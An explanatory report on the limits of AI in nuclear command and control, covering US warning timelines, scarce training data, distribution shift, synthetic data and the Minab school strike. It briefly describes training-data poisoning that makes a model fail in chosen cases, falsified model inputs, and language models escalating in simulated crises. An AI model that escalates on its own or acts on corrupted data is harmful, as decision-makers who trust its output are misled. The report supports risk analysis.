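# Explainability, data quality and unpredictability as limits on AI in nuclear decision-making

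## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI enters

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures and equipment that warn a government of nuclear attack, help its leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and carry their orders to the forces. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s. Newer software, which learns from examples, could help detect missile launches, combine reports from many sensors, judge an adversary's intentions and lay out options. American commanders want such tools but say a person will still decide on nuclear use. That person would, however, be relying on information that software had selected and interpreted. Three problems limit how far anyone can trust this software: the data behind it may not resemble a real nuclear crisis, the reasons for a particular output may be impossible to recover, and its behaviour in new situations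 is hard to predict.

### From the first signal to the order

The American system is the best documented, and it grew piecemeal. In 1957 the United States and Canada finished a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic to spot Soviet bombers. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) recounts that by then the Soviet Union had an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that those radars could not detect and that could arrive in less than thirty minutes. After decades of additions, the system includes an estimated 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to a figure cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The primer also cites a forecast that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

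The first sign of an attack would be the heat of missile exhaust, which infrared satellites detect during the boost phase, the few minutes in which a missile's engines burn. Cortino and Murphy say that satellites detect a launch within minutes of liftoff. Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer, put the time at about one minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*.

Ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile once it climbs above their horizons. They also serve as a check on the satellites. American practice requires "dual phenomenology", meaning two independent sources that work on different physical principles. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. The check is weaker in some directions. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice* that the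 United States is more exposed to missiles from the south because it has closed two south-facing radars, in Texas and Georgia.

The next step is assessment, the judgement of whether the data amount to an attack on North America, American forces or allies. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, has a leading role in it. The standard of proof varies. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, has released a redacted instruction on missile warning. According to the Nautilus Institute's summary of it (2026), the doctrine for regional theatres allows possible false warnings to gain more time to alert.

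If the signals still appear credible after checks, officers convene a series of secure conferences with fixed scripts. The early ones assess the warning data. When the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference deals with the response. A final conference oversees the transmission of orders. The participants include the president, the secretary of defense, Strategic Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The process can stop between stages. In 1979, when a training tape caused a false alarm at NORAD, officials never moved on to a missile attack conference.

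The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military aide carries a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and picks from a library of prepared strike options, which planners can supplement with options for the crisis at hand. The Pentagon's command centre then formats the order as a short encrypted message and sends it over several channels at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Crews compare the message with sealed codes. Two people must act before any weapon launches, and an ICBM cannot be recalled after launch.

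Published timings for this process come mostly from outside the government and are only roughly consistent. Jeffrey Lewis, a scholar of nonproliferation, started from a flight time of just under thirty minutes between Russia and the United States. The launch procedure takes about two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine-launched missiles, which leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for everything before it, including detection, assessment and the conferences. An older *Defense Primer* on nuclear command and control reports analysts' estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit organisation, estimates two or three minutes at best for weighing the options. These two figures measure slightly different things, and both depend on how long the assessment takes, which nobody outside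 the system can observe. All these estimates assume an intercontinental attack. For missiles from nearby submarines, or for hypersonic weapons, Hays gives a total warning time of only minutes.

| Step | Published timing |
|---|---|
| Satellite detection | About 1 minute after launch (Blair); "within minutes" (Cortino and Murphy) |
| Radar tracking, assessment and conferences | No separate public figure; they share the 18 to 28 minutes with the president's decision (Lewis) |
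| President's decision | Under 10 minutes (*Defense Primer*); 2 to 3 minutes at best (Nuclear Threat Initiative) |
| Launch procedure | About 2 minutes for ICBMs, 12 for submarine missiles (Lewis) |

### Launch on warning and the always/never rule

The pressure to decide quickly comes mostly from missiles in silos. Silos have fixed, known positions, so a president who waits may lose the missiles in them. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and could answer it later. Launch on warning is the policy or option of firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls this option "launch under attack", a phrase that Hays reserves for a response after the first nuclear detonations.

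According to War on the Rocks, an online journal of security policy, the American posture dates to 1979, when planners feared that thousands of Soviet missiles could destroy both the Minuteman ICBMs and the command posts in one strike. Insiders disagreed about the idea from early on. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that the science adviser Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, attacked it in the Washington Post. Supporters argue that an attacker gains nothing by aiming at silos that will be empty when its missiles arrive, while critics object that the president would be making an irreversible decision on sensor readings alone.

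The United States is deliberately unclear about how firmly it holds to this option. Hays writes that operational plans contain elements of three responses: launching on confirmed warning, launching after the first detonations, and riding out the whole attack before responding. The choice affects how much a president must trust warning software, because launching on warning means relying only on data and a person's or machine's interpretation of them, without the physical proof that riding out an attack would provide.

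Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without the president's authority. Officers call this the always/never rule, and its two demands are in tension. Some safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use work by slowing the process down. Permissive action links, for example, are electronic locks that prevent a crew from arming a weapon without the right code. Hays observes that their built-in friction may be a poor fit for AI systems tuned for speed. Warning software involves a similar trade-off. A low threshold for raising an alarm produces more false positives (alarms without an attack), while a high one produces more false negatives (attacks without an alarm). A better sensor or algorithm can reduce both kinds of error, but someone still has to choose the balance between them for any given system.

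### What is known about other states

Public accounts of the remaining nuclear-armed states tend to outline the command organisation but give little detail on how it works. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) compares several of these states. Russia, like the United States, has an ageing network of hundreds of nodes under a single decision-maker. China has a simpler system with less old hardware, which should let it introduce new technology faster. India has a Political Council, led by the prime minister and supported by an Executive Council. In Pakistan, the prime minister leads the National Command Authority, and a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, handles nuclear matters. India and Pakistan both keep their command hubs close to the political centre, so one failure could have wide effects.

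That comparison does not include minute-by-minute estimates like the American ones. India and Pakistan are neighbours, and regional missiles leave only minutes of warning, so their leaders probably have less time than the American estimates allow. Conclusions about AI based on the American decision chain may not apply to a state with less time, fewer sensors or a different division of authority.

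### Three kinds of software

"AI" in this field covers programs that work in quite different ways. The oldest kind is rule-based software, which follows rules written by people. A simplified rule might be to raise an alert if a hot spot exceeds a given brightness, lasts for twenty seconds and moves. Nuclear warning has long used automation of this general sort. In the 1950s the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data. Later radars filtered cluttered returns automatically, and from the 1970s American satellites automatically recognised infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from the background.

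A machine learning model gets its behaviour from data. To train one, engineers collect examples, such as satellite images that analysts have labelled "launch" or "no launch". The model computes an answer for each image from a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure compares each answer with the label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, going through the whole collection many times. Once the model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed while it classifies unlabelled images. Nobody writes down what a launch looks like, so whatever rule the model follows exists only in the combined effect of its parameters.

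Large language models are machine learning models trained on very large amounts of text. Given a prompt, the model generates a reply piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers often add some randomness to this process, so the same question can produce different replies. The largest models have billions or trillions of parameters.

Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that security planners have historically preferred deterministic systems, in which the same input always leads to the same output, because their reasoning is transparent and verifiable. A trained model with fixed parameters can also be deterministic, but its reasoning is harder to inspect than that of rule-based software, whose rules a person can read.

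### How far integration had gone by late 2026

Two uses are reasonably well documented in public sources. According to Mishra and Reiner, missile early-warning systems rely on rule-based software to identify launches and trajectories, and human operators validate the result. Pathfinder, a NORAD program, merges previously separate data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. NORAD says its operators can now assess threats faster. This account of Pathfinder comes from a March 2021 press report, which describes a general view of threats to North America but does not establish that the program's output enters the formal assessment of a nuclear attack.

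Beyond these two the evidence thins out quickly.

| Step in the chain | Documented in use | Tested, planned or only discussed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Rule-based detection, with validation by operators | Learned models that screen out space debris and solar reflections | Mishra and Reiner; Hays |
| Merging sensor data | Pathfinder | Missile Defense Agency experiments on telling trajectories apart; fusion of many cheaper satellites | Mishra and Reiner; Hays |
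| Assessing intentions and options | General statements about expert systems, without a named system | Simulation of an adversary's reactions; language software that searches reports and messages for signs of escalation | Mishra and Reiner; Hays |
| Sending orders | No named AI system | Automatic rerouting around jamming or cyberattack | Hays |

Official statements about AI have changed faster than documented practice. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before a system's output takes effect. But Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. The Federation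 of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* mentions AI in "some components" of the system, which could mean extensive use or very little.

Saltini and colleagues go further and call it highly likely that integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way. They point to Strategic Command's stated priorities and to the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with American nuclear weapons laboratories and the agencies that oversee them. They describe this work as research tasks and evaluations of language models' capabilities and risks in the nuclear domain. The work shows institutional interest, but it is weak evidence that language models are used anywhere in the chain from satellite warning to presidential decision. The relevant programmes are classified, so the inference could still be right.

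AI's clearest route into nuclear decisions may be indirect. Most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, and the Pentagon is building AI-supported data fusion for conventional command networks. A learned model could therefore shape a nuclear decision without anyone having approved it for that purpose. Today's warning satellites have passed a formal certification process meant to rule out ambiguity and error in the nuclear chain, but the larger, cheaper constellations that may soon contribute data have not. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to such data, and how anyone could certify the software that merges them. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Lieutenant General John Shanahan says that spreading AI across the wider enterprise would probably create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.

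By late 2026 the public record showed fairly modest use of AI: rule-based detection, at least one large data-fusion system, and experiments in several places, along with a declared intention to do more. Even modest use can matter a great deal. Among possible uses, Hays rates maintenance scheduling as low risk and automatic triage of information in command centres as medium risk, because triage changes what leaders see. His highest-risk class includes both machine-directed launch and threat assessment by opaque models that shortens the time for human decision.

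### The case for using AI

The first argument for using AI is that it could give decision-makers more time. Analysts have to combine infrared detections, radar tracks and intelligence reports within a few minutes, and the volume of data will grow as satellites multiply. Software can compare hundreds of streams at once. If it does so accurately, officers can reach a firm assessment sooner, which leaves more time for those further along the decision chain. If the president would otherwise have three minutes to deliberate and better data fusion saves two, the president has five, with no change to the missiles or the plans. Hays similarly argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so allow longer conferences with more participants.

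A second benefit is fewer missed signals. Hypersonic glide vehicles manoeuvre and are harder to track than ballistic missiles. A model that compares faint traces across several sensors might pick up a threat that no single sensor shows clearly. The same comparison could reduce false positives, since solar reflections and debris will usually fail to match on some other sensor. Hays also sees a use for AI in modelling escalation and pointing out options that advisers under stress would overlook. Saltini and colleagues add routing messages through a damaged network, which people cannot do fast enough.

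These benefits are expected, but neither work reports a measurement of minutes saved or errors avoided in nuclear warning. A faster assessment helps deliberation only if leaders use the extra time to deliberate, and Hays warns that predictive software might suggest pre-emption faster than politicians can examine the idea. The time saving also assumes that officers accept the output largely without checking it. If they cannot tell why a fused picture shows forty missiles where the radar operator sees four, they will have to use the saved minutes to go back through the raw data, or act on a picture they have not checked.

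### Predictability, explainability and data

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes two things that people want from military AI. One is predictability, which means that the system does what they expect. The other is understandability, which means that it does so for intelligible reasons.

Predictability is the degree to which a person can say in advance what a system will do in a given situation. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) uses much the same definition and stresses that it covers incorrect outcomes as well as correct ones. Explainability, the more common word for what Holland Michel calls understandability, is the degree to which a person can learn why a system gave a particular output. Data quality concerns the examples from which a model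 learned, which may be too few, wrongly labelled, artificial, or drawn from situations unlike those in which people will use the model. This last mismatch, called distribution shift, is one of the main causes of unpredictable behaviour.

Reliability, meaning how often a system fails, is different from all of these. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes it from predictability by noting that a failure can be predictable. For example, engineers might run a trained classifier on ten thousand recorded rocket plumes and find that it always recognises liquid-fuelled rockets and always mistakes one solid-fuelled type for another. Operators could then predict its answers, including the wrong ones, and plan around them, even if nobody could explain which features of the image produce those answers.

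The simple rule about hot spots can produce a false alarm that is fully explainable. A glint of sunlight will set off the alert if it is bright enough, lasts twenty seconds and drifts across the image. An analyst can read the rule, look at the three measurements and see exactly why the alarm sounded.

High average accuracy can also conceal frequent errors on rare events. Suppose a model is right about 99.9 per cent of 100,000 recorded events, which leaves 100 errors. If these were spread evenly over the record, they would be a nuisance. But if 100 of the events belong to large missile salvos and 90 of the errors fall among them, the model gets 90 per cent of the salvo events wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 99.9 per cent, and an operator who has seen only ordinary days has no reason to suspect a problem. Even this example is optimistic for nuclear warning, because it assumes that the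 record contains any salvos.

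## Training data for events that have hardly ever happened

No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so a developer who wants to train a model on such attacks has no recorded examples. The only two nuclear weapons used in war were bombs dropped from propeller-driven aircraft in 1945. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led a Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, made the lack of data his main objection in a public debate about AI in NC3. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, he asked, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, wanted software to recognize patterns, classify objects and calculate flight paths faster, so that leaders would have more time to decide.

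Mineiro and Scharre were partly talking about different tasks. Mineiro's examples mostly concern recognising a launch, for which there is plenty of data. Scharre's question applies more strongly to recognising an attack, and most of all to judging what an adversary intends.

### What the record holds for each task

Rockets carry satellites into orbit hundreds of times a year, and armed forces regularly test missiles. Most of these flights leave an infrared recording that can be labelled correctly, because the operator usually announces the launch. The physics is also well understood. Engineers can calculate the temperature of a rocket's exhaust, and the rocket brightens, accelerates and burns out on a schedule set by its fuel and stages.

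Telling a plume from the background is harder. The Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, quoted at length in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, lists aurora, solar glare and interference as sources of noise. These occur constantly, so a developer can collect thousands of examples of things that are not launches. The instruction, which dates from 2011 and may be out of date, also sorts American and Canadian launches by how likely sensors are to detect them, from flights that could trigger a warning report to small research rockets that sensors will probably miss. These launches give a developer both easy and hard cases. Even so, according to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but "can never" eliminate them.

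After recognising a launch, the next step is what the instruction calls discrimination, which means separating events that threaten the United States, its forces or its allies from those that do not. For a single missile this is largely a matter of ballistics, because its speed and direction when the engine stops determine roughly where it will land. Recent wars have also provided data on real salvos, such as the around 200 conventionally armed ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel in October 2024. But a large nuclear attack would probably involve longer ranges, more launch sites and an effort to blind the sensors first, and nobody has recorded an attack like that.

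The archives do contain false alarms. Bidt, a Bavarian research institute, points out that misread sensor data, transmission errors and computer faults have repeatedly led to reports of a nuclear missile attack. Since no such attack has taken place, all of those reports were wrong. A program that always answered "no attack" would have been right every time so far, but it would be useless because it could never detect a real one. The lack of real attacks in the data is a separate problem from their low base rate, which can make most alarms false even when a detector is very good.

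Training data on intent and escalation come from a handful of crises. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes this shortage as a common concern among specialists. The archives on the Cuban Missile Crisis run to many thousands of pages, but they give a model only one example of how a crisis ends. Every nuclear crisis has ended without nuclear use, so the data contain no variation in the outcome that matters most.

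The records are incomplete too. In October 1962 American officials did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear warheads, and found out only decades later. A model trained on the reports that reached President Kennedy would be missing one of the most dangerous facts of the crisis.

Scharre argued that AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty" and would therefore fail in a nuclear crisis. This is fairly accurate for narrow classifiers but too broad for the most capable general models of 2026, which often solve problems that appear nowhere in their training data. However, people can usually check the solution to a mathematical or programming problem, whereas nobody can check an estimate of an adversary's intentions before having to act on it. Human analysts have no experience of nuclear war either, so the lack of data is a reason not to rely heavily on anyone's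 judgement, whether or not they use software.

He also compared nuclear warning with self-driving cars, which have abundant real-world data and still sometimes crash into parked vehicles. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) lends this some support. American regulators require companies to report crashes that happen while the automation is engaged, and an analysis of such reports from San Francisco found that missed detections were one of four general types of failure. Engineers can study those reports and correct the software, but they have no comparable reports of missed nuclear attacks. However, a city street is a much more varied scene than a rocket plume, so the comparison is weak evidence about launch detection.

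### Missing and unrepresentative cases

Training reduces a model's average error on the examples in its training data. It does not guarantee a low error under distribution shift, when the model is used on different kinds of examples or on the same kinds in different proportions.

Suppose that 99 per cent of the launches in an archive are liquid-fuelled space rockets, which a model gets wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. The other 1 per cent are solid-fuelled missiles from mobile launchers, which it gets wrong 20 per cent of the time. Its average error is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.3 per cent. If a war begins and half of all launches come from mobile launchers, the average error rises to 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 10 per cent, although the model has not changed. The test score was correct only for peacetime because the archive did not represent the wartime mix of launches.

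If the archive contains no example of some missile, nobody can do this calculation, because the error rate for that missile is unknown. Many classifiers make the problem worse by choosing from a fixed list of categories. For example, a classifier might be trained on ICBM tests along familiar routes and satellite launches in all directions, then receive data on a new weapon that flies south, spends part of its journey in orbit and approaches the United States from an unexpected side. The closest category may be "satellite launch", and the model may assign it 97 per cent. That figure reflects only how much better the data fit this category than the others on the list, which has no "none of these" option. The operator would get a confident answer and no alarm. A new commercial rocket whose burn resembles that of an ICBM can cause the opposite error, a false alarm.

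Designers can add an "unknown" category. They then have to decide how unusual an object must be before the model puts it in that category, and they can test that setting only on unusual objects they have thought of.

*Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023) summarises a US Army Research Laboratory test of an image classifier on pictures of people, buildings and tanks taken from different angles. The classifier did worst when the camera was directly overhead and improved as the camera moved away and the angle became shallower, probably because its training images were taken from the ground. A satellite in a new orbit could cause a similar problem for a plume detector, though the size of the effect would depend on the system.

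The same data can mean different things in peacetime and in a crisis. Several submarines leaving port together in peacetime are usually on an exercise. During a crisis, their departure may mean that a government is protecting its forces from attack or preparing to attack. A model that learned the peacetime association will keep applying it during the crisis.

Crisis procedures can also alter the data. Hayes reports that, to prevent accidental releases, operators in the regional warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. Software trained on peacetime reports would then receive reports released with a weaker safeguard against accidents, probably when officers relied on the software most.

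*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) bases a wider argument about military autonomous systems on these mismatches. Such systems need data that are complete, accurate, relevant and similar to the data used in development, all of which is hard to achieve in war. Some failures are therefore certain, even though nobody can predict what they will be. Soldiers who know that a camera confuses trees with people can watch for that error, as Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* explains. If testing never revealed the error, they have no reason to doubt the output until the harm is done.

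Holland Michel writes about weapons on a battlefield, where dust, smoke and improvised tactics constantly disturb the data. An early-warning satellite works in a more orderly environment. His argument applies most directly when an enemy is jamming, damaging or deceiving the sensors, which is also when a real nuclear attack is most likely.

### Defects in the records themselves

Data can also be flawed for reasons unrelated to novelty. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues name the quality, availability and bias of data as causes of unpredictable results from military AI.

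A model trained on wrong labels learns to repeat the mistakes. The missile-warning instruction uses the term "event mistyping" for reports that put a missile in the wrong category. Correct typing matters because it triggers particular actions further up the chain. Operators who discover a mistyping must explain its causes in a daily situation report. If the correction stays in that report while the original label goes into the archive, a developer who later trains a model on the archive will reward it for the same error.

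Some labels are disputed because experts disagree about what happened. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. American intelligence analysts concluded in a 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and concluded that their fear may have been genuine. Anyone using the episode to train a model of Soviet behaviour must choose whether to label the alert as posturing or as a sign of fear, and the model learns to classify similar alerts the same way. A user who later reads "posturing, 80 per cent" cannot tell from the output that historians dispute the label used in training.

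Agencies' choices about what to collect also shape the result. Kostopoulos (2019) stresses in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that people decide which data to gather, how to gather them and what is worth processing. Satellites and analysts concentrate on places where someone already expects a threat. A model trained on the data they collect may rate a region as quiet because few people have looked at it.

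Secrecy keeps useful examples from being pooled. Deng cites a survey of US Defense Department personnel, published in 2020, in which only 29 per cent said that more than three-quarters of data reached the appropriate people. Among active-duty staff, 65 per cent said that warfighters spent more time looking for the right data than using them. The survey covered military intelligence data in general. Nuclear warning data could be better organised, but they are also more closely guarded, and even allies hesitate to share sensitive data with each other. Two agencies may each hold half of the evidence about a rare type of event, leaving a model trained by either with too few examples to recognise it.

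An adversary may also corrupt data on purpose. An attacker who alters a small part of the training set could make a model fail in a few chosen situations, which ordinary tests might never include, while it stays accurate in most others. Su and colleagues add that opacity makes these errors hard to notice. An attacker may instead falsify the data the model receives in use. Sharon Weiner, a professor of international relations, told Coda Story that a hacker might want to insert unreliable data into a system instead of stopping it. The system could then raise a false alarm or fail to raise a real one. Officers who merely suspect tampering might also ignore an accurate warning.

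Perhaps the most ordinary defect is data that was correct when someone entered it but is now out of date. A model can't detect this unless it also receives newer evidence or treats a record's age as a reason for doubt.

### The strike on the school in Minab

In 2026 outdated records may have contributed to the deaths of more than a hundred children. On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed there and at an adjacent pharmacy, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. Associated Press (2026) reports that at least one American missile struck the school. According to Airwars, as of June the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, but had said the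 attack "correlated" with American strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided it from the base years earlier, and that the school had a playground and sports markings. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents that the school also had a website and had been publicly visible online for years.

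The causes are less certain, because the Pentagon has kept its inquiry private. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that investigators had submitted their findings in April to US Central Command, which ran the campaign. Members of Congress demanded the release of the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by late November. Accounts of what went wrong therefore rely mostly on unnamed officials.

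Those accounts agree that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the authoritative target database, which still listed the site as a military facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, adds that this database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Iran's navy, the supposed occupant of the site, had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026). If that is why nobody updated the record, a bias in intelligence collection left the entry out of date.

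The military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises a Bloomberg report on the inquiry. It says the target passed review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and that confidence in its military status stayed high throughout. Planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Central Command had also cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

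Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither account establishes that a model selected the school. Bloomberg's sources said that some personnel had expected Maven to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as quoted in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

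The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a further allegation. Three sources told CNN that people had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed such alerts. This account is compatible with the story of the lost note, because a general alert about the age of a record differs from a specific report that a building is now a school. But the two failures call for different remedies, since connecting the databases would have delivered the analyst's note but done nothing about staff who were already dismissing alerts.

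Palantir has since reportedly added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Such checks could work well where newer evidence exists, as it did on the public internet in the Minab case.

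The Minab strike was conventional and has little bearing on launch detection, where the data are seconds old. It is more relevant to software that recommends nuclear strike options or interprets an adversary's movements, because such software would depend on records of bases, command posts and units that people compiled over many years. If the press accounts are right, the successive human reviews in the Minab case added little protection because the reviewers all began with the same wrong entry.

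### Simulated attacks and assumed enemies

When recorded examples are missing, developers can create synthetic data. Deng describes several ways to do this. In rules-based methods, people specify the possible values and how they relate. Agent-based models simulate many actors, each with its own behaviour, and record what happens when they interact. Generative models learn the statistical pattern of existing examples and produce new ones. In a common design, one neural network generates images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and training continues until the second network can no longer tell them apart.

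Synthetic data can improve AI models. Deng reports a study of air-quality data that had gaps because a sensor had failed. A prediction model trained on a synthetic version of the data performed better than one trained on the original, possibly because the synthetic version filled those gaps. The chip company NVIDIA found that AI navigation improved when at least half of the training data were synthetic, according to C4ISRNET (2019). For launch detection, engineers could simulate the same plume from many angles, through thin and thick cloud, and automatically attach the correct label to every image. Simulating more angles might also have fixed the Army classifier's trouble with overhead views.

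Simulated images still differ slightly from recorded ones, and Deng warns that sophisticated models often learn to exploit such discrepancies. A detector might rely on an unnaturally smooth edge that the simulator gives every plume, score very well on simulated tests and then miss a real launch. Engineers call this problem the reality gap, and for launches they can measure it by running the trained model on recordings of actual rockets.

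Simulations cannot make up for the lack of real data on nuclear attacks. Deng uses weighted dice to explain how developers can generate data without original recordings. Someone who knows the physics can calculate how the dice will fall. The same approach works for a rocket plume, but physics cannot predict an enemy's war plan. To simulate an attack, a designer has to decide how many missiles the enemy fires, from where and in what order, whether it attacks satellites first, and whether it begins with one missile or five hundred. Each decision is a guess about people who have good reason to do something unexpected. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, also lists the adversary among the things that developers of military simulations often cannot model.

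A model trained on simulated attacks reproduces its designers' guesses. Suppose the designers believe that no rational enemy would open a war with a single missile. Every simulated attack in the training set then has at least fifty missiles, and single launches appear only as tests or accidents. The trained model gives a single incoming missile a very low probability of being an attack. An officer may take this as independent confirmation of the planning staff's view, although the estimate is based on the staff's own assumption. Testing will not expose the problem if the test scenarios come from the same simulator, because a high score then shows only that the model's output matches the designers' assumptions.

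A developer could ask separate teams to invent different enemies and keep one team's scenarios for testing. If the model's accuracy fell sharply on the unfamiliar scenarios, its users would know that its answers depended on who wrote them. Similar accuracy on both sets would be encouraging, but it would not show that a real enemy resembled any of the invented ones. Generative models do not solve this problem, because they produce variations on existing examples and there is no recorded nuclear attack to vary. One advantage of synthetic data, according to Deng, is that people tend to trust them less than real data and may therefore check them more carefully.

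### What language models can learn from public text

Su and colleagues write that the lack of data on nuclear use "compels reliance" on large language models. These models can learn from plentiful public text about nuclear war, including histories, memoirs, declassified documents, official doctrine, treaties, academic work on deterrence, news reports, war-game scenarios and a great deal of fiction. A model can learn the vocabulary, the standard arguments and the course of the best-known crises from this text, and can often summarise them well.

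Most people who write about nuclear decisions never took part in one, and those who did often wrote years later, with reputations to protect. Dramatic episodes also attract more writing than quiet ones, so the Cuban Missile Crisis is covered at length while the many occasions on which an officer dismissed an odd signal are barely recorded. Fiction and war games tend to include escalation because it holds the interest of readers and players. Researchers have seen models escalate in simulated crises, and this imbalance in the training data may contribute, although other parts of their training could also explain it.

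Current war plans, recent intelligence and the actual standards for judging an attack are mostly absent from public sources. Even the missile-warning instruction, an unusually detailed public document that the Nautilus Institute obtained in 2018 through a freedom-of-information request, has gaps. Its 111 pages mention ten measures that the military uses to evaluate its warning reports, but censors removed the measures themselves. Hayes states that they relate to criteria such as the time between a sensor's detection and the receipt of a report, but readers cannot check this against the released text. He calls the "walkers" mentioned in the document "likely" to be staff who move between consoles to collect and reconcile information. A language model trained on his article might repeat both points as established facts.

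Public text about the other nuclear-armed states is even scarcer. A model asked how Chinese or North Korean leaders would react to a particular alert can draw on few first-hand accounts and many foreign analyses, some of which repeat one another. It will probably still produce a fluent answer, and readers can't tell from the fluency how little evidence there is. A government could train a model further on its classified archives to add missing procedures and intelligence reports, but those archives contain no examples of nuclear war either, and only partial evidence of what foreign leaders were thinking.

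## What an alarm is worth when attacks are almost unknown

An alarm from a very accurate detector can still be almost certainly false if attacks hardly ever happen. The chance that missiles are really on their way depends both on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, meaning how often attacks occur at all. Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem of probability, combines the two. It is easiest to use in the form of odds:

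odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of an alarm during an attack divided by the chance of an alarm when there is no attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. A detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one of every 10,000 days. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900, so an alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 9,900. The odds rise from about 1 to 1,000,000 before the alarm to 9,900 to 1,000,000 after it, which is a probability of about 1 per cent.

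Counting cases gives the same answer. In a billion such periods, the detector would catch 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Although the detector rarely makes a mistake, false alarms would outnumber correct ones by about a hundred to one because attacks are even rarer.

If a second detector has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first one's, alarms from both multiply the original odds of an attack by 9,900 twice. This raises the odds to about 98 to 1, a probability of about 99 per cent. In the billion periods, both detectors would sound in about 980 attacks and in about ten periods without one.

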